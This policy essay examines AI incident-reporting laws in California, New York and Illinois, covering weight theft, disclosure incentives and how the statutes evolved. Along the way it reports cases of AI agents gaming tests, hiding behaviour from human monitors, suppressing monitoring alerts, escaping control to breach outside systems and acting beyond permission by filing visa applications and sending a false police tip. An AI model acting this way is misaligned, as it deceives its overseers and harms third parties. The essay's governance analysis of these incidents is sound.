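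The fourth premise is therefore plausible. A state needs a model's advice less than an amateur does, because it already has trained hackers and biologists, but it can make good use of the extra labour, as the 2025 espionage campaign showed. Anthropic ended Claude's part in that campaign by banning the accounts. If the attackers had been running a stolen copy, Anthropic would have had no accounts to ban and probably wouldn't have known about the campaign.

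### Whether anyone would notice

The theft of a model's weights is harder to notice than the theft of a laptop, because the thief takes only a copy. The company still has the originals and the model keeps answering customers as before, so the only evidence may be a line in a log.

Companies do miss unauthorised access. The contractors who used Mythos Preview had access for several weeks, and Anthropic found out through an outside tip. Its monitoring did better in October 2026, when a security start-up called Cathedral tested its defences. Chowdhary reports in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (2026) that Cathedral's AI agents got into some of Anthropic's business systems through other companies' sales, personnel and IT software, and reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about advanced models. Anthropic said that its monitoring flagged some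 of the activity before Cathedral reported it, that it cut off access the same day, and that the agents never reached source code or model weights.

The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic says Cathedral overstated the implications for national security and did not disclose all of its testing, while Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum. A list of salaries might help a thief decide which engineer to bribe or impersonate, but it is not enough to run a model. Unlike a real thief, Cathedral told Anthropic what it had done.

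RAND cites two incidents in which the weights of a leading model of the day leaked and could not be recovered, though it treats one of them as debatable. A Meta language model appeared online in March 2023, and a model from the French company Mistral leaked in January 2024. Both were far too small to count as frontier models under today's state laws. Since then, no developer appears to have publicly confirmed that an outsider stole the weights of a closed frontier model.

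This absence of confirmed thefts is only weak evidence that none has happened. A developer may not have noticed a theft, or may have kept quiet about it, as OpenAI did for more than a year about a 2023 breach of its internal messaging system. A state that had stolen a model would have no reason to disclose it.

The third premise also limits what a reporting duty can do, because a company can't report a theft it hasn't noticed. A law that punished late reports but required no monitoring might reward a company for not looking. Anthropic partly addresses this by starting the 15 days when a developer discovers the incident or learns facts that would give it a reasonable belief that one has occurred. It also proposes a separate requirement for a security programme.

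### Two hours to copy, fifteen days to report

Copying a model takes far less time than any of the usual reporting periods. Suppose again that a model has one trillion weights and that each takes up one byte. The file is then 10^12 bytes, or 8 × 10^12 bits. A link that carries one gigabit (10^9 bits) per second would need

8 × 10^12 ÷ 10^9 = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours.

This estimate assumes that the thief already has access to the weights in readable form, can use the link's full capacity, loses none of it to technical overhead and sets off no alarm. Transfer time increases in proportion to file size and decreases in proportion to link speed. At two bytes per weight, the transfer takes 4.4 hours. On a ten-gigabit link, the original file takes about 13 minutes. A cautious thief might use only a hundredth of the one-gigabit link to blend in with other traffic, in which case the transfer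 would take a little over nine days.

That last figure shows why RAND considers the size of frontier models an advantage for defenders. Large transfers are easier to spot, and a developer can slow them by limiting how much data may leave the machines that hold the weights. An employee with a portable drive would bypass the network, but would need physical access to the machines and would have to carry the drive out.

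The fifteen-day reporting period begins when the developer discovers the theft. Fifteen days is long enough to send the file 162 times over the one-gigabit link, but the transfer has usually finished before the period begins, so even a one-hour deadline would not have stopped it. If the developer catches a slow theft in progress, it can cut the connection itself without waiting for a government. The right deadline therefore depends on what a government can usefully do after the theft.

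### What a report can still achieve

Some responses are urgent. If the thief is an employee, the police may be able to arrest him before he boards a plane or makes a second copy. If the weights are on a rented server in a friendly country, a court there may be able to freeze the server. The OpenAI case shows roughly how fast an arrest can happen, since the FBI made one nine days after the company found the recorder. A developer that took all of its 15 days to report would have lost the chance to make an arrest that quickly.

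Working out who was responsible takes longer. A developer can see which account the intruder used and where the data went first, but an intelligence agency may recognise the same servers or methods from other break-ins. If it can identify a state, the government can impose sanctions, restrict exports of the chips the thief needs to run the model at scale, or prosecute individuals if they travel. These measures make the theft less useful and perhaps discourage the next one, but they don't recover the weights, and a state that values the model highly may accept the penalties.

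A report also lets the government warn other developers, who probably use some of the same software and may face the same intruder. The distillation advisory from NSA, CISA and FBI is one such warning. It explains that the Chinese companies spread their requests over several providers so that no single one would see the whole campaign. It also describes their methods and tells developers which patterns to look for. But it came out almost two years after the campaigns began, and the response to a stolen copy would need to be faster.

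Preparing defences may be the most valuable response, and it is possible because the developer knows what was stolen and can test its own copy. If the model is good at finding flaws in a particular kind of industrial software, the developer can use that copy to look for the flaws first, and the government can get power companies and hospitals to fix them. If the model is good at biology, health agencies can check whether they have suitable tests and vaccines. This work could take months, so each week of warning is useful even when nobody can catch the thief.

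These benefits do not depend on anyone having been hurt. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) tests a set of reporting criteria on ten AI incidents and places theft of weights among the few events that should trigger an immediate report before any confirmed harm. Under its criteria, such early reports are justified when three conditions all hold: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the cause and the resulting harm. Theft clearly meets the third condition, because the developer sees the copying but any harm happens on someone else's machines.

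The likelihood of severe harm depends on the model and the thief. The theft of a model that could help a novice make a pathogen would be alarming almost no matter who stole it. If the model is no more capable than one anyone can download, the theft is mostly a commercial loss.

### If open models are only months behind

The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, are some months behind the best closed ones. If a model nearly as good will soon be free to download, a thief gains a few months' advantage at most, and the government may not finish tracing the theft before the stolen model is obsolete. On this view, a special duty to report thefts protects companies' investments more than it protects the public.

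This is the strongest objection to the argument, and for some models it is correct. RAND says that once a model is publicly available, securing particular copies of it no longer has any value. The same is roughly true of a closed model that open ones have overtaken. But the state laws define a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, so an older model still counts even when better ones are freely available. Reporting the theft of such a model would be a small burden, but the government would not learn much from it about danger to the public.

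The objection is weaker for new models. A few months matter in hacking, because an attacker needs only to find a flaw before the defenders fix it. The attackers in the 2025 espionage campaign managed with a model far behind those of late 2026. A thief who wanted to make a pathogen would need the model only until he had learned what he wanted to know, and the later release of an equally good open model would not undo that.

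A thief could also steal models that customers cannot use. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal system called Model 2, which SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes as more capable than Claude Mythos 5. The company told Axios, in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), that it trains many exploratory versions it does not intend to release. Comparisons between open models and released closed models therefore understate what a thief might gain. An unreleased model may also lack some safeguards its developer would have added before selling access.

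The gap may not stay the same. If the NSA, CISA and the FBI are right that Chinese developers depend heavily on distillation, better defences against it could leave open models further behind. Stealing weights would then become more attractive, because the legitimate alternatives would be worse by comparison. A thief could also close the gap at once by publishing the stolen weights, as happened with Meta's model in 2023, giving everyone who had been waiting for a free model of that quality access to one.

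Even where the objection succeeds, it affects when a theft should be reported more than whether it should be. If a stolen model is most dangerous in its first few months, a warning is most useful in the first few days. Waiting for proof of harm would delay the warning until it was too late to help.

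## Why a legal duty rather than voluntary disclosure

Developers can warn others about misuse or theft without a law requiring it, and some already do. The economic argument for a legal duty is that a developer bears most of the burden of disclosure while other people get most of the benefit, so a developer that considers only its own interests will disclose too little.

### Who pays for a disclosure

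If a developer announces that an intruder has spent a month in its systems, some customers may leave, rivals will mention the breach in their sales pitches, and anyone who wants to sue will have a dated admission. Hoefer points out that a candid report may set out what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew. Those details could be as useful to a plaintiff or a prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident.

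Reporting an incident mostly benefits the other developers and likely targets who receive the warning. The developer that reports it benefits a little too, because a disaster at one AI company would hurt all the others.

Part of what a developer loses by disclosing an incident is a transfer to its competitors rather than a loss to society. If a bank moves its business from a developer that disclosed an intrusion to a rival that did not, the rival gains roughly what the developer loses. The rival may even have had the same intruder and said nothing, so voluntary disclosure can leave the more honest company worse off.

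### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented for illustration. A company has had a serious security failure, and disclosing it publicly would cost D = $50 million in lost business and legal fees. If the company keeps quiet, there is a chance p = 10% that the story will come out anyway. Being caught would cost C = $120 million more than keeping the secret, because the company would face both the original embarrassment and the charge of concealment. If it cares only about money, it discloses when

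p × C > D.

Here p × C = 0.10 × $120 million = $12 million, far less than $50 million, so the company stays silent. It would stay silent even if its warning saved other people $200 million, because it doesn't count their savings.

California's law sets a maximum civil penalty of $1 million per violation for a large frontier developer that fails to report a critical safety incident. The amount depends on how serious the violation is, and only the attorney general can sue for it. If one unreported incident counts as one violation, the maximum fine raises C to $121 million and the expected cost of silence to $12.1 million. That is an increase of $100,000, when silence was $38 million less expensive than reporting. A fine would have to exceed $380 million to change the decision by itself. The maximum is also less than 0.2% of any large developer's yearly revenue, since "large" developers have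 more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

European fines are much bigger. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the European Commission gained the power in August 2026 to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $10 billion in turnover could be fined up to $300 million. In the example, this would raise the expected cost of silence to $42 million, still slightly too little to make the company disclose. If the chance of exposure were 12% instead of 10%, the expected cost would be $50.4 million and the company would disclose.

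### What else could make the duty bite

A legal duty can also make reporting cheaper. The three state laws exempt incident reports from public-records requests, so a company can tell the government without telling its customers. Suppose a confidential report costs $5 million to prepare, and there is still a 10% chance that the incident becomes public, which would cost the company the usual $50 million. The expected cost of reporting is then $5 million + 0.10 × $50 million = $10 million. This is less than the $12 million expected cost of not reporting, so the company reports even without a fine, provided the agency keeps the report confidential. A government could offer the same protection to companies that report voluntarily, so this is partly an argument for confidential channels in general.

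Employees can raise the chance of exposure. With no fine and no confidential channel, the company in the example would disclose only if that chance were above about 42%. A legal duty lets an employee who knows about an unreported incident point to a definite breach of the law, when otherwise she might only be able to say that she disagrees with the company's decision. The whistleblower protections in the state laws then make it safer for her to speak up.

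A legal duty also changes the advice that executives get. A company's lawyers can respectably recommend silence when disclosure is voluntary, but under a duty they would be recommending that the company break the law. Many lawyers would refuse to give that advice, and many executives would refuse to follow it, whatever the size of the fine. The formula omits this effect, which may matter more than any of the factors it includes.

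Some evidence suggests that companies prepare for such laws. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Six months later, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* included a section on detecting critical safety incidents and reporting them externally. OpenAI (2026) said the document explained how its practices fit California's law and the EU's code of practice. The laws may not have created those practices, since OpenAI had told the institute that it already had internal protocols for AI safety incidents.

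Finally, an unreported incident could become part of a larger case. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the attorney general might argue that breaking a reporting law is an unlawful practice. He is already suing OpenAI under the Unfair Competition Law over the Hugging Face breach. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), he is seeking $2,500 for each alleged violation by each defendant, the surrender of any profits from them, and court orders to stop the practices. An order that changes how a company tests its models could cost it far more than $1 million.

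The White House has so far relied on a demand for reporting. Its task force announced in October 2026 that reporting was "not optional", but the statement did not make clear what the penalties would be (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). Companies that want government contracts or goodwill may comply anyway.

### Two incidents OpenAI kept quiet

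Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. He did not reach the systems where the company builds and stores its models. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times report, says that executives told the staff in April 2023 but did not tell the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. They reasoned that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, and they believed he was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. The public learned of the break-in 15 months after the staff did.

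The executives may have been right about the hacker, but they had a stake in the answer. An intelligence agency is better equipped to judge, since a hacker working for a state would also try to look like a private individual. Some of their staff were less confident. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a manager at OpenAI, wrote to the board after the breach that the company was not doing enough to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. He later lost his job. He called his dismissal politically motivated, while OpenAI said his concerns had not led to his departure.

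This is how the formula predicts a company will behave when exposure is unlikely. But the incident is weaker support for the laws now in force. The hacker took no weights and injured nobody, so California's law would not require a report of the same break-in today.

The other case took place on DseWiki, a public German-language wiki for programmers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI agents took it over in the spring of 2026. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that they made more than 15,000 edits over roughly two months. The agents used the pages to exchange tips on cheating in OpenAI's tests and on hiding their behaviour from human monitors. When the site's moderators began deleting pages in June, one agent posted a way to reach a backup page.

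The public learned about this from outside researchers, led by a group called the Nightingale Collective, who rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). About half of the accounts had names referring to OpenAI. The activity stopped abruptly after the site received visits linked to OpenAI web addresses, so the researchers inferred that employees had found the agents and shut them down.

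Satter (2026) reported for Reuters that OpenAI officials had known about the episode for weeks and kept it quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressured them to say nothing, and OpenAI denied that its lawyers had done so. The company acknowledged the episode on 5 September, after Reuters reported it.

According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*, OpenAI explained that it treated the Hugging Face breach as a security incident and disclosed it the next day, but treated the wiki episode as misalignment, meaning that a model failed to follow people's intentions. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports that OpenAI saw no need to announce the wiki episode because it resembled others it had already shared. OpenAI added that the industry had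 no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. This may well be true, but it is also a reason to have a law, which could set that standard.

The wiki episode fits the formula less well than the 2023 break-in does. Accounts with names like OpenAIResearcher had made thousands of posts on a public site, so exposure was fairly likely, and a company that calculated carefully might have disclosed the episode. Perhaps the executives misjudged the odds, or were too busy with Hugging Face to consider them. A rule that takes the decision away from the company would help with such mistakes as well as with deliberate silence.

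OpenAI sent the European Commission a report on the wiki. After the Hugging Face breach, Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar had asked the company whether it knew of similar cases, and Ryan said it had refused to answer. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who campaigns for AI regulation, asked whether OpenAI had deliberately stonewalled Congress while answering the EU, and whether this proved the need for mandatory rules. The contrast suggests that a legal duty makes a difference, but the Commission would not say when the report arrived. If OpenAI filed it after the Reuters story, the publicity may have prompted it more than the law did.

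### Reports that nobody required

Anthropic's conduct is the best evidence for relying on voluntary disclosure. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach on 21 July, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described its models' break-ins at three organisations and encouraged other developers to conduct similar reviews.

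In late September, Anthropic discovered that one of its models had submitted visa applications, one in May and 19 in August, and it told the State Department in October. Curi and colleagues describe the White House's reporting demand as a response to this disclosure, so the demand can't have caused it. The department might never have worked out where the applications came from, so according to the formula, Anthropic should have kept quiet.

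The formula may understate how much concealment would have harmed Anthropic in particular. The company markets itself partly on safety and was preparing to offer shares to the public. Some of its staff presumably also thought reporting was right. A government can't count on every developer having the same motives.

Anthropic was not always quick either. One of its models sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, but the company did not detect it until late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised the delay. Most of it came before Anthropic noticed the tip, and a deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened that part.

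The Frontier Model Forum's March 2025 agreement gives members a different incentive to share warnings, because they can expect warnings in return. A member that shares therefore recovers some of the benefit that would otherwise go to others. The agreement also makes sharing with a rival less risky, because recipients may use the information only for listed safety purposes, such as improving their safeguards or detecting threats. The Forum reports that the first year led to concrete safety and security improvements at member companies.

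It gives no examples of those improvements, and the Future of Life Institute found it unclear exactly how members use the agreement. The institute also found no public evidence that xAI, which was not in the forum's pilot, systematically shared such information with other companies. Reciprocal sharing works best among companies that already want to take part.

These cases can't show how often companies stay silent, because a successfully concealed incident can't be studied. The best available figures come from investigations in the autumn of 2026. California's attorney general says OpenAI acknowledged to his office more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. It had publicly disclosed 27, about a third. Mills (2026) reported in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into far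 more incidents, many of them not yet public.

Most of the incidents Mills describes had caused no known real-world harm. Her total also includes failed attempts and tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. A company could have left some of these unannounced without hiding anything important, but outsiders could not check which ones it had left out. Nearly all of these figures concern loss of control. Thefts of weights are probably easier to keep quiet, since they are less likely to leave public evidence such as thousands of posts on a wiki.

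### The incentive not to look

A duty to report what a company discovers can discourage it from looking. If each of Anthropic's three findings in July had carried a legal deadline and a possible fine, its lawyers might have questioned the need to search 141,000 test runs. A company that never reads its logs can truthfully say it has little to report. This worry is reasonable, though nobody appears to have measured the effect among AI developers.

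Voluntary disclosure can discourage companies from looking for incidents, because a company that finds none has nothing embarrassing to announce or conceal. A law can at least require them to look. OpenAI proposed such a rule in August 2026, asking California to make developers monitor models for potential serious incidents during training and testing.

Ignorance is also a poor legal defence if a court thinks the company should have known. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI, among other things, of ignoring or missing signs of escaping agents in the weeks before the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI says it learned of the breach from Hugging Face.

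A monitoring rule would be hard to write well. Someone would have to decide how many logs a company must read and how carefully, and a company could comply by running a simple filter that catches very little. Governments would still need other sources of information, including outsiders like the researchers who reconstructed the wiki.

### Lawsuits and candour

A company lawyer who followed the news in late 2026 could easily have concluded that being candid about problems gets a company sued. When Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, he cited the company's own publications against it. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that these included OpenAI's disclosure that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. The complaint also cites the company's admission that it had lost control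 of agents more than 80 times.

Four days earlier, a group of non-profits had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists the false Philadelphia tip among its examples of models acting without human control. Anthropic had already confirmed the incident in a public report.

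Congress and federal agencies have also asked for more information. After Anthropic's July disclosure, Rep. Casar's office demanded information about the company's security incidents, and a follow-up letter asked about its internal rules on when to report incidents to the government and the people affected. In October, CBS News reported that the Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents, and the commission later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs the White House task force that tells companies to disclose incidents immediately.

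OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the California lawsuit appeared to single out his company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had made "an extensive and transparent effort" since July, including by publishing technical and independent reports. If a company publishes more than its rivals and is then the one the state sues, the rivals will learn to publish less.

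But Bonta is suing OpenAI for more than its candor. He alleges that its public promises about safety were misleading, and that it answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. No court has ruled on these allegations.

Lawsuits also weaken the case for voluntary disclosure more than the case for a legal duty. They raise D, the cost of disclosing in the formula, so fewer companies will volunteer. A company with a duty to report can't escape legal risk by staying silent, because silence is then unlawful.

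A company that is legally required to report can still satisfy the law while revealing as little as possible. One remedy is a safe harbour, a promise to limit or rule out the use of a good-faith report against the company that sent it. Aviation authorities give limited immunity to people who report their own mistakes, also to encourage candour. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* summarises a proposal, led by the legal scholar Noam Kolt, that would combine safe harbours with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting.

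### Voluntary channels and OpenAI's request

The best argument for voluntary channels is that they can carry information no sensible law would require. For example, a filter that almost failed may be worth discussing even though nobody was hurt. An engineer might describe it on the phone to someone she trusts at another company, but would never report it on a form that lawyers have to approve. The Frontier Model Forum wants to keep this kind of early signal out of mandatory reporting.

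Kolt and his co-authors suggest ways to strengthen voluntary channels. An intermediary could remove the developer's name from a damaging report. Developers could also pay a deposit and get it back gradually as they take part in good faith, so a company that stopped sharing would lose money.

Voluntary channels are weakest when a company has something serious to hide, because it can then stop sharing. The forum accepts some mandatory reports alongside voluntary sharing, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about how many kinds of event the duty should cover.

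Supporters of a legal duty emphasise that a law applies to everyone. Tyler Johnston, who founded the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Nolan that voluntary disclosure "has its limits" and that legislators should expand existing laws so that the public hears about the next incident, whichever company causes it. On 3 August, the chief executive of Hugging Face called for a law requiring AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents.

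Eighteen days later, OpenAI made a similar request. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes OpenAI as the first major AI lab to ask for changes to SB 53. In 2024, OpenAI and other large technology companies opposed the stricter bill that Newsom vetoed, arguing that it would chill the AI economy. OpenAI did not support SB 53 until after Newsom had signed it. Nathan Calvin, who has followed OpenAI's dealings over the bill, found the company's account of its support "a little funny" but welcomed the request. Pranav Dixit of Business Insider offered a more cynical reading, in which OpenAI gets to advertise how good its unreleased models are at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down.

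OpenAI also had a commercial reason to want such a law. It had just disclosed an embarrassing incident, and a legal duty would require its rivals to disclose theirs.

The company asked for a narrow duty, however. It wanted the law to cover models still in training or testing, but only for conduct that could bypass another party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. The Hugging Face breach would qualify. The wiki takeover and the visa applications probably would not, because anyone could edit the wiki or fill in the visa form.

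## Which events the laws make reportable

California's law requires frontier developers to report four kinds of event, which it calls critical safety incidents. Roughly, these are a breach of a model's weights that hurts someone, catastrophic harm, a loss of control that hurts someone, and a model deceiving its developer. New York's amended law uses the same wording, and Illinois's law covers the same four kinds. Each definition contains several conditions, and a developer must report an event only if it meets all of them.

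### Stolen or altered weights

In AGORA's copy of the California statute, the theft clause covers "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" a frontier model's weights that "results in death or bodily injury". An event qualifies only if all of these are true:

- the weights belong to a frontier model;
- someone gained access to them, changed them or copied them out;
- that person had no permission to do so;
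- somebody has died or suffered a bodily injury;
- the breach led to that death or injury.

A developer can often establish the first three from its own records, but the last two depend on events that may happen months later in another country. Suppose a thief copies the weights in March and sells them to someone who uses the model in November to plan a poisoning. The developer would have to hear about the poisoning, learn that the poisoner had used an AI model, and recognise the model as its own before it knew it had anything to report. The statute does not define how close the link between the breach and the injury must be.

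The link is easier to trace when an intruder alters a model on the developer's own servers. The intruder might change the weights of a model used in hospitals so that it recommends the wrong doses. The developer could then compare the altered weights with a clean copy and look up which hospitals had received bad advice.

One injured person is enough, and the injury apparently need not be serious. The legislators wrote "serious injury" and "serious physical injury" elsewhere in the statute, so they probably omitted "serious" here deliberately. Financial harm does not count. If the buyer in the example used the model to empty a bank's accounts, the theft clause would not apply, even if the bank collapsed.

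The bill's history suggests that the words about death and injury apply to unauthorised access as well as exfiltration, so access by itself would not be reportable. In September 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the final amendments as limiting certain kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm". A lawyer might still argue that the words apply only to exfiltration.

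The clause does not cover people who download weights a developer has published, because they have permission. Harm they then do with the model could still fall under another clause.

### Harm on a catastrophic scale

Misuse is reportable mainly under a clause covering "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. To fall within the clause, an event must meet these conditions:

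- harm has occurred, and it came from a single incident;
- in that incident, a frontier model did one of the things the definition lists, such as giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction;
- the developer's development, storage, use or deployment of the model contributed materially to the harm;
- the risk was foreseeable and material;
- none of the statute's exclusions applies, such as the one for information that is publicly available elsewhere.

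The clause does not state how much harm must have occurred. Suppose a man uses a model's expert help to make a nerve agent and releases it in a railway station, killing 12 people and injuring nobody else. Because the statute defines the risk by its outcome, the clause is most naturally read as requiring more than 50 actual casualties before the risk has materialised. On that reading, the developer would have nothing to report under this clause. One could also argue that the risk materialised when he released the agent, and that the low death toll was luck.

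The foreseeability condition also conflicts with one hope for incident reporting, that it would reveal dangers nobody had thought to list in advance. If a model contributes to a disaster that no reasonable developer could have foreseen, the developer can argue that the disaster did not come from a catastrophic risk as the statute defines it, even though governments would most want to hear about disasters of this kind.

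The word "storage" suggests that a developer can contribute to a catastrophe by failing to keep its weights safe from theft. If a stolen model carried out a cyberattack by itself and did $2 billion of damage without injuring anyone, this clause could cover the event even though the theft clause would not. The developer would still have to find out that the model was its own.

### Loss of control

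A developer must also report a loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury. As with theft, one injury is enough and property damage does not count.

The statute does not define "loss of control", and it is unclear whose control matters. The definition of catastrophic risk mentions a model evading the control of "its frontier developer or user", but the loss-of-control clause names neither. If a factory's AI agent ignores a supervisor's instruction to stop a machine and a worker loses a finger, the user has lost control of the agent, but the developer may never have had control over that machine. A cautious developer would report the accident, but a less cautious one could argue that the agent had merely malfunctioned.

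There is no exception for tests. If a model escapes from a safety test and someone gets hurt, the developer has to report it.

### Deceiving the developer

The deception clause is the only one that does not require anyone to have been harmed. It has five conditions:

- a frontier model uses deceptive techniques;
- it uses them against its own developer;
- it does so to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring;
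- this happens outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior";
- the manner of the deception demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A model that lies to a customer, or to an outside company whose systems it is attacking, does not meet the second condition. The third condition seems to cover failed attempts, since it concerns the purpose of the deception and does not require success.

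The exception for evaluations covers only tests designed to elicit deception. If researchers stage a test to see whether a model will switch off its monitor and lie about it, any lie it tells is exempt. The exception does not apply if the same model switches off a monitor during an ordinary test of its programming skill.

Most disputes would probably concern the final condition. The statute does not define the baseline from which the risk must have increased, or how large an increase is material. If a model hides its mistakes from a monitor, one developer could conclude that it might one day hide something worse, while another could treat the behaviour as a minor fault that was quickly fixed. The developer makes this judgement first, and if it decides that the risk has not materially increased, the state may never learn about the behaviour.

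This clause also makes the reporting rules oddly stricter for a model that copies itself than for theft. A developer may have to report that a model tricked its monitoring and copied its own weights to an outside server, even if no one has been hurt. If a human intruder copies the same weights to the same server, the developer need not report it until someone is injured. Neither copy can be recalled, and the intruder is more likely to have a buyer.

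### Small differences in New York

The New York State Senate's text of the amended RAISE Act repeats California's four definitions almost word for word. California's duty to report begins when a developer discovers a critical safety incident, but New York's can also begin when the developer learns enough facts to support a reasonable belief that one has occurred. A company that strongly suspects its stolen model was used in a poisoning would therefore find it harder to justify waiting for proof in New York.

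New York's act applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. It exempts accredited New York colleges and universities to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models.

Neither state's definition deals clearly with models that other companies have modified. In her memo on signing the original act, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), Governor Hochul assumed that developers would sometimes report incidents involving such models and allowed them to describe the limits of what they knew.

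### How theft came to require an injury

Legislators in both states began with much broader theft clauses. California's first version was in SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to the legal blog Inside Global Tech, the bill defined an "AI safety incident" as one that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm in one of four ways. One was the theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release or escape of a model's weights, or unauthorised access to them. A theft that increased this risk could qualify even if nobody was hurt.

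SB 53 did not include incident reporting at first. The Senate Judiciary Committee's April 2025 digest describes a bill about a public computing cluster and whistleblower protection. Senator Wiener added the reporting duty after Newsom's working group published its recommendations that June.

The July 2025 version had the broadest theft clause. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it would have required developers to report any unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration of a model's weights, even without harm or increased risk. This version also covered a loss of control that damaged only property, and deception of the developer even if it did not show an increase in catastrophic risk.

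That month Wiener agreed to add a fifth kind of incident: a model first reaching one of the danger thresholds in its developer's own safety protocol. For example, if a company had decided in advance that a certain score on a biology test meant a model could help novices make a weapon, it would have had to tell the state about the first model to reach that score. This requirement was removed by September.

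Business groups objected to the July bill, but they did not ask for an injury requirement in the letters in the committee's analysis. The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade associations complained that developers would have to report incidents involving systems that someone else controlled. They wanted legislators to "eliminate vague triggers" and allow more time for investigation. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, objected that companies might be liable for what a model might enable rather than what it had "demonstrably done". That complaint concerned the definition of catastrophic risk, but limiting incidents to actual harm partly addresses it.

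The bill as amended on 5 September 2025 included the words "that results in death or bodily injury". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed this change among several that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Other changes removed independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The loss-of-control category no longer covered property damage, and deception became reportable only if it showed materially increased catastrophic risk.

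The public record does not show who proposed the injury requirement. At a hearing on 11 September, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Wiener said he had worked intensively with stakeholders, including the governor's administration. Adam Billen of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, said the final amendments came from negotiations with stakeholders and the administration. Wiener described many of the changes but did not mention the theft clause, and nobody asked about it. The committee passed the bill by 12 votes to 1.

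Industry objections clearly influenced the September amendments as a whole, but that does not establish that a particular company asked for the change to the theft clause or that Newsom insisted on it. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* lists OpenAI among the bill's opponents and reports Encode's account that the governor's office helped shape the final text, but it does not link either of them to the clause. Anthropic supported the September version, although nine months later it proposed that developers report thefts without waiting for harm.

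There was a reasonable case for narrowing the July text. Read literally, it would have required a developer to notify the state whenever an employee opened a file of weights without the right permission, even if he closed it a minute later. But the legislators could have excluded such trivial cases without requiring an injury, by using SB 1047's test of whether the breach had increased the risk of serious harm. They used a similar test for deception in the same amendments.

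Suppose someone has copied the weights of a new frontier model and nobody knows what the thief has done with them. SB 1047 would have required the developer to report the theft if it had demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, which it probably would have if the model had dangerous abilities. The July 2025 text would have required a report whether or not the theft had increased that risk. Under the law as enacted, the developer does not have to report anything at this stage.

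### The same change in New York

New York's legislature passed a theft clause much like the one in SB 1047. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), in the version passed that June, counted theft of a model's weights as a "safety incident" if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The act defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, that a developer's model caused or materially enabled in certain ways.

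The June version also covered several events that the amended act leaves out or treats less clearly:

- an inadvertent release of the weights, such as an employee publishing them by mistake;
- unauthorised use of a model, which could include someone using a stolen password without ever getting the weights;
- a critical failure of a technical or administrative control, such as a broken filter that for a week let through requests for help with weapons.

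Each event would still have been reportable only if it provided evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The item on failed controls would have covered some near misses, because the developer would have had to report a sufficiently dangerous failure even if no one had exploited it.

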